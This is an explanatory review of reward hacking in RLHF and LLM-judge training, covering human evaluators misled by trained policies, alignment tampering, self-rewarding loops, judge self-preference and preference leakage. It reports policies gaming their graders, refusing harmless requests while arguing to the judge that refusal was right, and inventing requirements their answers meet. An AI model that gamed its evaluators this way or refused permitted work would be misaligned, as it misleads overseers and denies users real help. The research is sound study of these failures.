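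Disagreement between evaluators can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose every preference model in an ensemble adds one point to any answer that contains an apology. Penalizing disagreement won't help, because the models agree on the extra point. The scores would also be the same if apologies really made answers one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove in general that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish such cases, so the developer needs outside evidence.

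The measured gains from combining evaluators were small. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems, and five evaluators chose among them. On the 120 problems reserved for testing, the five together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single evaluator (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). Choosing by average score gave a correct answer on 10% of these problems, although 37% had a correct answer among the 32.

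Taking the lowest score, penalising disagreement and weighting the evaluators by their errors did no better than the plain average, within the uncertainty. Coste and colleagues saw the average fail when the labels were noisy, but they selected from up to 12,500 answers. Selecting from only 32, as here, optimises the score much less strongly, so the results don't contradict each other. The language model also solved only about 3% of the items, too few for the test to detect small differences between the rules.

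Choosing a held-out evaluator is difficult too. Afrin and Shihab compared two evaluators from different model families and found a rank correlation between them of 0.42 on the mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, the two evaluators tended to rank answers in opposite orders, so a policy that passed a check with one might well have failed with the other.

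### When people approve wrong answers

Human judgement is the usual outside evidence, but people can also be poor judges of an optimised answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on tasks with known correct answers. In the first task, a policy read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

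The researchers trained policies for the reading task with PPO against two preference models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general comparisons from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a preference model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

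The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. They had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question and could see the passage. They had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. They did not know whether an answer was produced before or after training, and they earned more for correct judgements.

Training barely changed how often the policies were right, but it changed how people judged their answers. The false approval rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, on questions the policy got wrong both before and after training.

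| Task and training score | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific preference model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preference model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Random guessing would give a 50% error rate, so the readers were weak judges even before the training. With the task-specific preference model, they ended up worse than chance.

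Approval rates show which of two models is more accurate only if evaluators misjudge both models' answers at the same rates. Suppose both models are right half the time and evaluators accept 80% of the right answers from each. If they also accept 41% of the first model's wrong answers and 65% of the second's, the approval rates are 60.5% and 72.5%, although the models are equally accurate. Asking more people the same question would measure the approval rates more precisely but would not correct for the difference in errors.

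The trained policies' wrong answers were harder to spot. In the reading task, their arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. In programming, some wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote, and their more tangled structure made the errors harder to find by reading. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

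Wen and colleagues presented this as an unintended effect of standard training, but a later re-analysis by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on that. They examined the code and found that it cut off the stories so early that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The preference models weren't given the stories. So the policy usually couldn't find the right answer, and the preference model couldn't reward it for doing so, but a persuasive argument could still raise the score.

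When they reran the original reading experiment with the general preference model, the score rose and accuracy fell slightly, as before. They then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer language model that could read them, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the score. When they restored the shortened stories but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, but its accuracy did not fall. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to improve, but the older model or the lack of reasoning must also have affected the original result.

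Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since human evaluators often lack the time to read everything. That is true of some human feedback, but their paper did not mention these limits, and a developer who noticed that most prompts lacked the necessary text would normally fix them. The reading results are therefore weak evidence about well-run training, but better evidence about what can happen when a policy can raise its score by sounding right and has no practical way to answer correctly.

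Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so the finding that people accepted more of these policies' wrong answers still stands. They also did not retrain a policy for programming. In the programming experiment, the experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. The training score for programming was based on two simple tests, so the result shows that people can miss the same errors as a training score, but not how often this would happen with a preference model.

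## Retraining the preference model on the assistant's own answers

A developer who retrains the preference model as the policy changes works in rounds:

1. Train a policy to raise the preference model's score.
2. Ask people to compare pairs of that policy's answers.
3. Train a new preference model on these comparisons, usually together with the old ones.
4. Train a policy against the new preference model and return to step 2.

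Bai and colleagues call this iterated online training. "Online" usually describes one model that keeps learning, but Anthropic trained new models in every round.

### Which errors new comparisons correct

Suppose a preference model wrongly adds a point to any answer with a bulleted list. The policy learns to answer simple questions with lists. When people compare these answers with plain ones, they often choose the plain ones, and retraining the preference model on their choices removes the bonus. Training pushes the policy toward answers the preference model overrates, so the new comparisons cover the cases where the preference model most needs correcting.

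Retraining can't correct a mistake that the labellers share, because their choices in every round add more evidence in its favour.

A habit that appears in all of the policy's answers also escapes correction. Let q be the part of the score that reflects quality, let f be 1 if an answer has the habit and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be the bonus that the preference model gives the habit. The predicted preference between answers A and B depends on

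r(A) − r(B) = q(A) − q(B) + b(f(A) − f(B))

If both answers have the habit, the last term is zero and b does not affect the training loss. So if a policy ends every answer with a summary, comparisons between its answers don't show whether people want summaries. That information has to come from older comparisons or another model's answers.

### Anthropic's weekly updates

Bai and colleagues' preference models had been trained on too few high-scoring answers. To collect more, they had crowdworkers compare answers from their latest policies, and they updated the models roughly weekly for about five weeks. This produced 22,000 helpfulness comparisons, which they added to 44,000 from the initial model and 52,000 from best-of-n sampling. They collected no new harmlessness comparisons in this phase.

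The final preference model, trained on all the data, agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of held-out comparisons from the initial model, 70% of those from best-of-n sampling and 67% of those from the online policies. Its scores for the answers rose across the three sets. Accuracy could fall this way without retraining having made the preference model worse, because good answers tend to score closer together. Even a perfect model would reach only 74% on pairs 1.05 points apart and 67% on pairs 0.71 points apart.

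Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online policies to policies trained only on the earlier data. But the online policies were also trained with about 20% more comparisons and better settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained one preference model on about 44,000 comparisons from the initial model, and another on the same number drawn equally from the initial model, best-of-n sampling and the online policies. They trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each preference model, with identical settings. Crowdworkers preferred the policy whose preference model was trained on the mixed data.

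The source of the comparisons therefore mattered as well as their number. The experiment doesn't show how much the online answers contributed, because the mixture also contained best-of-n answers. Bai and colleagues add that their pool of crowdworkers changed during the project and probably got better, which may also have improved the later comparisons. Retraining didn't remove the mismatch between the preference model's predictions and crowdworkers' ratings.

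They also worried that reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers more alike, which would narrow the data it generates. To counter this, they deployed several versions of the policy at once, taken from different rounds and points in training. Comparisons between versions can also reveal tendencies that only some of them have.

### Four rounds with a gold model

Anthropic tested one way of running the loop. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared several, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. In each of four rounds, the gold model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained a 70-million-parameter proxy preference model on these labels, then used PPO to train a 410-million-parameter policy against it. They ran most versions with eight random seeds.

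The proxy and gold scores moved closer together with each round, and the gold score at a given KL divergence rose. Most methods gained little after the third round, and all still showed some overoptimisation in the fourth. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth, it stayed positive beyond that distance if the policy restarted from its original version each round.

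Keeping all the old comparisons worked best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. Sampling from every round while holding the total constant did only slightly better than using only the newest comparisons. This suggests that most of the benefit came from having more data, since by the fourth round the full collection was four times as large as either of the other two datasets. However, keeping all the comparisons makes the preference model take longer to train with each round.

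Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the preference models from successive rounds. With the small proxies, averaging the models' scores or parameters did about as well as using the newest model alone. By the fourth round with 160-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score did nearly as well as keeping all the data.

The choice of starting point for the policy mattered a great deal:

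| Policy's starting point in each round | Result over four rounds |
|---|---|
| The original imitation-trained model | Least overoptimisation and the best final gold scores |
| A point between the previous round's start and finish | Steady improvement on average, but badly overoptimised runs did not recover |
| The previous round's final policy | Average gold score no higher than zero in rounds three and four |

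A new preference model is therefore not enough to repair a policy that has already learned to exploit the old one. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure in the last row to prolonged optimisation, which left the policy's answers too similar for it to learn from. Restarting the policy, as Anthropic had done, avoids this problem but also discards anything useful it had learned.

The experiment may overstate the benefit of retraining, because Wolf and colleagues trained their first proxies on only 1,000 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues' proxies did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. A developer who starts with a stronger preference model has less to gain. Wolf and colleagues also treated the gold model's judgments as the truth, so their experiment could not show whether repeated labelling entrenches people's mistakes.

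### How the policy shapes its next objective

The preference model determines which answers the policy learns to give, and the next preference model learns from those answers. Zhang, Jia and colleagues note in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) that errors in feedback can affect later learning because each policy update changes the next round of training data.

Wolf and colleagues connect the loop to performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what they predict. Let D(φ) be the answers of a policy trained against a preference model with parameters φ. The preference model is performatively stable if retraining it on those answers gives the same model back:

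φ* = the φ that minimises the average loss on D(φ*)

A known theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges to such a point under certain conditions. One of them is that a small change in the preference model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO generally violates this condition, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

Stability would not make the preference model correct either. In the earlier example of a policy that summarises every answer, new comparisons never include an answer without a summary, so they would not correct the preference model if it scored summaries wrongly.

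### When the better answers carry a bias

The policy can also mislead the next preference model if its better answers tend to contain some irrelevant feature. People choose those answers for their quality, but a comparison doesn't record the reason, so the preference model may learn to reward the feature too. To test this, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model so that its good answers often mentioned "AI", relevant or not, and its poorer answers did not.

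GPT-4.1 ranked four of the policy's answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst became a training pair. In 41.2% of pairs only the better answer mentioned AI, and in 0.1% only the worse one did. In a survey with human labellers, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%. When two answers differed in little besides the word "AI", GPT-4.1 chose the one without it 79.4% of the time, so it was not favouring the word itself.

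The preference model trained on these pairs instead gave the higher score to the answer with the word in 76.9% of such matched pairs. Across all the pairs, answers with the word scored an average of 0.61 points higher, which implies a win rate of about 65%. Training the policy with PPO on this score raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%. DPO on the same comparisons had the same effect, while best-of-16 selection raised the share from 20% to 60%. GPT-4.1 also rated the answers as better after training, so a developer who watched only the win rate would have thought the run was successful.

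In those experiments, the habit appeared mainly on prompts that contained a certain phrase. Hahm and colleagues also built a policy that had the habit on all kinds of prompts. If a share p of a policy's answers mention AI, best-of-n can return such an answer only when at least one of the n answers mentions it. The share of winners that mention AI is therefore at most 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and it reaches that limit if such answers always win.

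| n | Winners that mentioned AI | Maximum from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 70.2% |
| 4 | 81.6% | 91.1% |
| 8 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 16 | 97.2% | 100.0% |

The results come close to the maximum, so the selection worked almost as if mentioning AI were the goal.

The effect was smaller when the answers with the word were only slightly better, with best-of-16 raising their share from 11% to 33%. Their share did not rise when they were no better. The researchers repeated the best-of-n experiment with nine other biases, including brand promotion, sexism and self-preservation, and selection amplified all of them.

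Part of this effect does not depend on a biased preference model. Hahm and colleagues used four outside preference models that favoured the answer without the word in matched pairs, and best-of-n still increased the bias. The models correctly picked the better answers, but the policy produced few good answers without the word.

To isolate the effect of the comparisons, the researchers trained preference models on the biased policy's data and used them to train two models that lacked the habit. The share of answers that mentioned AI rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. Comparison data can therefore pass a habit from one policy to another, though the effect was much weaker than in the original policy. In a separate test with best-of-n selection, the bias grew even when only 5% of the comparisons favoured an answer with the word over one without it.

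The remedies that Hahm and colleagues tested reduced either the bias or the improvement in quality, but did not preserve one while removing the other. With PPO, three preference models designed to resist exploitation gave these results:

| Preference model | Highest share of answers mentioning AI | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| WARM, which averages several models' parameters | 100% | Above 90% |
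| RRM, which adds training pairs meant to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM, which limits how much information about an answer can affect its score | 59% | 64% |

They also ran the loop for five rounds, keeping all the old comparisons and restarting from the original policy each time. The bias grew about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. It grew more slowly in the fourth and much more slowly in the fifth, but so did the win rate.

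The delay occurred because nearly every new answer after the first round mentioned AI, so most new pairs had the word on both sides and gave no evidence against it. By the fifth round, only a third of the prompts in the collection came from the original policy. The new comparisons had diluted the misleading ones without contradicting them. If the researchers had continued from the previous policy instead of restarting, it would probably have kept mentioning AI, because the new comparisons did little to discourage this.

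Pairs of answers that differ only in the suspect feature would directly contradict what the preference model mistakenly learned, but a developer has to know which feature to vary. Hahm and colleagues tried to find unknown biases by checking whether a policy's answers to a prompt fell into two distinct groups with different scores. The test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the biased policy and two for an ordinary one, but its false positive rate in identifying the affected prompts was 56%.

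Tampering requires no intent, and the policy need not know that it is in training. Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between bias and quality, and they leave open whether links this strong arise in ordinary training. Weaker links are plausible, since good answers often differ from bad ones in length and tone as well as substance.

### One model that writes and grades

Self-rewarding training removes the separate preference model and most of the human labels. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 grading examples chosen to match human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt, graded each answer three times from 0 to 5, and averaged the grades. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-graded answers to each prompt for DPO. They ran two such rounds, with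 about 4,000 and 7,000 pairs.

| Stage | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | Agreement with human rankings | Answer length relative to first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| After human examples | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1.0 |
| After one self-graded round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1.4 |
| After two self-graded rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2.3 |

Yuan and colleagues take the second column of figures as a sign that the model became a better judge as it became a better assistant. But people wrote the answers in that test, so it doesn't show how well the model judged its own answers, as it had to do in training.

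The answers also grew longer, which is another reason for caution, because GPT-4 did most of the final judging and language models tend to rate longer answers higher. The researchers themselves also preferred the later versions in a blind check, but it covered only 50 prompts. Mathematics and reasoning improved only slightly, and the share of school mathematics problems the model solved fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues did not study whether the model had learned to exploit its own grading.

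The loop also relied on other models. A separate model wrote the new prompts, and the researchers used Claude 2 to decide when to stop each stage of training. The results therefore don't show what would have happened if the researchers had also used the model's own grades to decide when to stop.

A simplified version helps to explain what self-grading can and can't add. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, a theoretical paper from 2026, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current policy gives it. If DPO-style training with coefficient β fits these rewards exactly, the next policy satisfies

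πₜ₊₁(y|x) ∝ πₜ(y|x)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the first answer's share rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. This helps if the favoured answer is right, but an error becomes entrenched just as quickly because no new information enters the loop. Written grades can draw on knowledge that the answer probabilities don't reflect, so this is only a partial model of Yuan and colleagues' method. It fits their view that the training mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had.

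Later methods try to improve the grading. In Meta-Rewarding, described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (first published in 2024), the model also grades its own grades and learns from the result. Its developers argue that unless the judge improves, its feedback stops being useful and the policy begins to exploit it. They also correct for answer length. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the weakness in mathematics by having the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. Both methods still use the same model as writer and judge. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) notes that this makes it harder to ensure that the rewards are accurate.

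### Ratings that rise within one conversation

A model can also inflate its own ratings without any training. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used the same model as author and judge of 23 college application essays. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, the author rewrote it, and the cycle ran five times. Three people with a background in the humanities scored every version by the same written criteria, and no one saw more than one version of the same essay.

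With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones, which stalled and fell in the last round. In one example, the judge raised its style score from 5 to 8 over two rewrites that changed heavy rain to "torrential rain" and added a closing passage about what the writer had learned. Grammar and punctuation was the only criterion on which the human scores also kept rising.

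Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score each essay without the conversation that had produced it. These scores stayed close to the human ones, so using a language model as judge did not alone explain the inflation. The inflation depended mostly on whether author and judge saw the same history. When both saw one earlier round, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and when both saw three, the gap was larger. When one saw a single round and the other saw three, the gap was not statistically significant.

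Their explanation is that a shared history leads both roles to misread the criteria in the same way. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but human scores also rose in the later rounds. The simplest precaution for a developer who uses self-refinement is to have a fresh copy of the model score the final text without seeing the earlier drafts or feedback, although the experiment tested this only on essays.

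## Language models as judges in both training and benchmarks

An LLM judge can link training to evaluation even if the developer doesn't reuse a preference model. For example, a developer might use GPT-4o to write example answers, label pairs of answers or reward a policy during training. A public benchmark might then judge the finished assistant with GPT-4o, a related model, or an unrelated model with similar preferences. Two popular benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 with 805 questions and Arena-Hard with 500, use an LLM judge to compare each assistant's answers with another model's and report the share of wins. An assistant that has learned to produce answers such judges prefer will win more often, whether or not people find its answers better.

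### Judges that favour their own text

Self-preference is the tendency of a judge to rate its own text above other text that people consider equally good. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested for it with 2,000 news articles. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised the articles, and each model then compared its own summaries with those written by the other models and by people. LLM judges' choices often depend on the order in which the options appear. When the order was swapped, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%, so the researchers averaged each judge's confidence over both orders.

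The study had no human ratings of the summaries, but it could compare the judges with each other. If GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with an average confidence of 0.7, and GPT-3.5 judges by the same standards, then GPT-3.5's average confidence in its own summaries should be 0.3. For every pair of models, however, the two judges' confidence in their own summaries added up to more than 1. That could be favouritism, but it would also happen if the models had different standards for a good summary and each wrote to its own.

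Panickssery and colleagues tested whether the models could recognise their own work. GPT-4 distinguished its summaries from the others 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and their self-preference rose roughly in line with their accuracy. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship between recognition and self-preference. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also preferred whichever summary was labelled as theirs, even when the label was false. The researchers stress that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

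A strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) distinguishes this legitimate self-preference from the harmful kind, in which a judge favours its own answer although the other is objectively better. Much of the self-preference in capable models was legitimate. Harmful self-preference persisted, mainly on questions the judge answered badly. Stronger models were wrong less often, but showed more harmful self-preference when they were. Having the judge write out a long chain of reasoning before its verdict reduced harmful self-preference.

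### Assistants trained on the judge's output

Barring a judge from grading its own answers doesn't prevent bias if the other models it grades have learned to write like it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied assistants trained on text from the judge or a related model. They define two models as related if they are the same model, if one was fine-tuned from the other or trained on its output, or if both belong to the same family, such as GPT.

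Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then used each set of answers to train a separate copy of a smaller model, the student. They used versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B without instruction training, because that training might already have exposed them to another model's answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

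For each student, Li and colleagues calculated how far its own teacher's verdict exceeded the average verdict:

excess = (win rate from its teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

Each student's win rate is averaged over two judges, its own teacher and the rival student's teacher. The student's excess is the percentage by which its own teacher's figure exceeds that average, and the leakage score is the mean excess of the two students. If GPT-4o gives its student a 62% win rate over Gemini's student, and Gemini gives the same student 38%, the average is 50% and the excess is 12 points, or 24% of the average. A leakage score of 24% can therefore correspond to a 12-point rise in the win rate.

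Averaged over both benchmarks, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%, respectively. For GPT-4o and Llama, the scores were close to zero. This may mean that both judges were unbiased, but the score would also be near zero if they shared a preference and overrated the same student equally.

For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the researchers varied how the judge was connected to the training:

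| Connection between judge and training | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them, using different prompts | 22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge wrote them (such as GPT-4o for GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| A distant relative of the judge wrote them (such as GPT-4o for GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |
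| The judge chose between answers, and the student learned from its choices by DPO | 5.2% |

The bias passed almost unchanged through an intermediate model, so a developer's model can pick up a judge's style from a dataset without the developer knowing that the judge helped produce it. The bias also grew with the share of synthetic answers in the training data, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared.

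The DPO result is the closest to training on a preference model, because the judge supplied comparisons instead of text to imitate. Its score of 5.2% is modest, but DPO on fixed pairs gives a model fewer opportunities to exploit a judge than reinforcement learning does.

Self-recognition doesn't seem to explain the leakage. When asked to identify their students' answers, the judges did little better than guessing, and sometimes worse. But a small classifier told the three students apart 82.4% of the time, so their answers carried traces of their teachers. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic habits, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting lowered it to 9.8%.

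### What unrelated judges have in common

Using a judge from another developer should remove much of this favouritism, but not preferences that most judges share. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 LLM judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers. Each judge chose an overall winner and separately compared the answers on 87 qualities, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail.

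The judges mostly agreed on the qualities of the responses but differed in how much weight they gave them. On average, two judges agreed on the winner in 74.0% of pairs and on individual qualities in 88.2% of comparisons. When two judges that relied heavily on position were excluded, even judges that chose different winners agreed on 85.9% of the qualities. In one example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans, though all found the same plan more specific.

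Much of this agreement is presumably correct, since one plan can actually be more specific than another. But a policy that learns to look specific to one judge could also do well with other judges that reward specificity. Agreement was lower on some of the most important qualities, including factual accuracy, on which two judges that chose different winners agreed only 64.2% of the time.

### Accurate judges that train worse policies

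The most accurate preference model doesn't always train the best policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) found the same for generative LLM judges, which write a verdict as text instead of outputting a score.

The researchers chose creative writing because no program can check whether a story is good. They trained a gold evaluator with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. It picked the story with more votes in 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to relabel roughly 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, and trained proxy judges of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the relabelled pairs.

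Each proxy had two versions. The answer-only version learned to output a verdict directly by imitating the gold evaluator's labels. The thinking version wrote out its reasoning first and learned by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same prompt and favours the more successful ones. Its reward depended only on the final verdict, so nothing checked the reasoning.

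The researchers then used the proxies to train policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with online DPO. At each step, the current policy wrote two stories for each prompt, a proxy compared them in both orders, and the policy learned from the result. Every ten steps, the researchers collected stories for a fixed set of prompts. They had the proxy and the gold evaluator compare stories from different stages of training, and computed separate Elo ratings from each evaluator's choices.

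At every size, the thinking judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges on the human-written stories, but training with them usually produced worse policies. For each size, the table shows the highest gold rating reached with an answer-only judge minus the highest reached with a thinking judge.

| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead in Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
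| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, which corresponds to a 67% win rate. The intervals reflect only chance in the comparisons between stories, not how much the results would vary if the policies were trained again.

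One run used a 4-billion-parameter policy and a thinking judge of the same size. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's Elo rating from that judge rose by 163 points, while its rating from the gold evaluator fell by 301. These changes imply that the policy's judge would prefer the later stories 72% of the time, while the gold evaluator would prefer the earlier ones 85% of the time.

More training can also make a judge more accurate but less useful as a source of reward. Raychev and colleagues saved copies of a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge as its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%, and trained a policy with each. A policy trained with a 79.2%-accurate copy got a better gold rating than the one trained with the final, 82.3%-accurate copy.

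Accuracy counts errors, but their effect on training depends on where they occur. Let Δ be how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the better story than of the worse one, compared with the starting policy. The DPO loss is log(1 + exp(−βΔ)) if the judge labels the pair correctly and log(1 + exp(βΔ)) if it reverses the labels. The gradients, which determine how training changes the policy, differ by

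∇loss(wrong label) − ∇loss(right label) = β∇Δ

The direction of ∇Δ depends on the two stories. Suppose two judges each get 20% of pairs wrong. One judge's errors are random, so they push the policy in different directions and partly cancel. The other judge's errors all favour melodramatic endings, so they add up and the policy learns to write melodrama. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation, but they lacked the data to test it.

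Training with larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With answer-only judges and a 4-billion-parameter policy, the average of the five highest gold ratings rose from 1,467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1,630 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Size helped less consistently with thinking judges, where the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

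Larger policies reached higher peaks, but with a thinking judge the largest also peaked earliest. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and the smaller ones near the end of the run. Gao and colleagues had found no sign that larger policies exploited errors faster, but they measured progress by KL divergence, and a larger policy may reach the same divergence in fewer steps.

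The experiment is only weak evidence that answer-only judges lead to better writing. The gold evaluator is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model, like the judges that performed best, so it may have some of the same preferences. When a larger Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from the best policies, it chose the answer-only policy's story in 42, which is no clear advantage. In the setting where policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories opened with the same line. People reading several of these stories would probably mind the repetition, but a judge that compares one pair at a time can't detect it.

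### Answers that win without answering

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* and got the opposite ranking, with reasoning judges producing the higher gold scores. But when they read the answers that had earned those scores, they found the answers useless.

The gold evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 judges were trained on its scores. Policies trained against judges that gave a score directly showed the usual overoptimisation, and most eventually got the top score of 9 from their own judge. Larger judges delayed the fall in the gold score, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

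The reasoning judges had first learned to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning. Policies trained against them improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, and then their gold scores rose quickly. By then, a policy that started from Llama 3.1 8B was refusing harmless requests and adding text meant to convince the judge that refusing was right. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 answers and found this in all of them. They rewrote the gold evaluator's instructions several times to describe the trick, but it still gave high scores.

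The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that the researchers hadn't used in training. It has different questions, compares answers in pairs and in this test used GPT-4.1 as the judge. On creative writing, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of much more capable models such as Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but it scored only 39.1% on hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained against a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, about level with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. This policy did respond to the questions, but it also made up requirements that its answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's.

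OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so the two judges may share weaknesses that another company's model would lack. Policies that started from two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark. Still, a small policy found a way to get high scores from a judge that had played no part in its training, which is the situation where a developer would hope to rely on a second judge.

The training method may explain why the two experiments ranked reasoning judges differently. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, much as Raychev and colleagues had, and policies trained against those judges scored poorly with the gold evaluator. The successful judges had copied the gold evaluator's reasoning, and may have copied its blind spots too. Agreement with the gold evaluator on a fixed test would not have shown which judges would succeed. On a scale where 100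 is perfect agreement, a judge that scored directly using written criteria reached 89.7, compared with 85.9 for the smaller reasoning judge. Policies trained against the direct-scoring judge nevertheless overoptimised.

When a non-answer wins, the judge is rewarding something with no value to the user, which is a more basic fault than a bias towards length or style. A simple way to check a benchmark for this fault is to submit an empty answer, or the same fixed text, for every question. Such an entry should lose nearly every comparison because it contains no information about any question. If it wins often, a high score on that benchmark is not evidence of ability. A benchmark that passes may still be vulnerable, since a policy in training tries far more variations than a person testing a few fixed texts. Reading some of the answers produced by Liu and colleagues' policies was the surest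 way to discover the fault in those policies.

### Chatbot Arena and the Llama 4 entry

Chatbot Arena relies on people's votes instead of an LLM judge, but developers can optimise for its voters too. Many developers use the site to compare unfinished models, learn from the prompts and votes it provides, and advertise their leaderboard rank. The same voters therefore evaluate models for much of the industry.

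Meta's Llama 4 release in April 2025 showed how misleading the resulting score can be. Meta's launch announcement advertised a leaderboard score of 1417 for what it described as an experimental chat version, which was not the model the public could download. LMArena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, said Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (both quoted in Willison, 2025).

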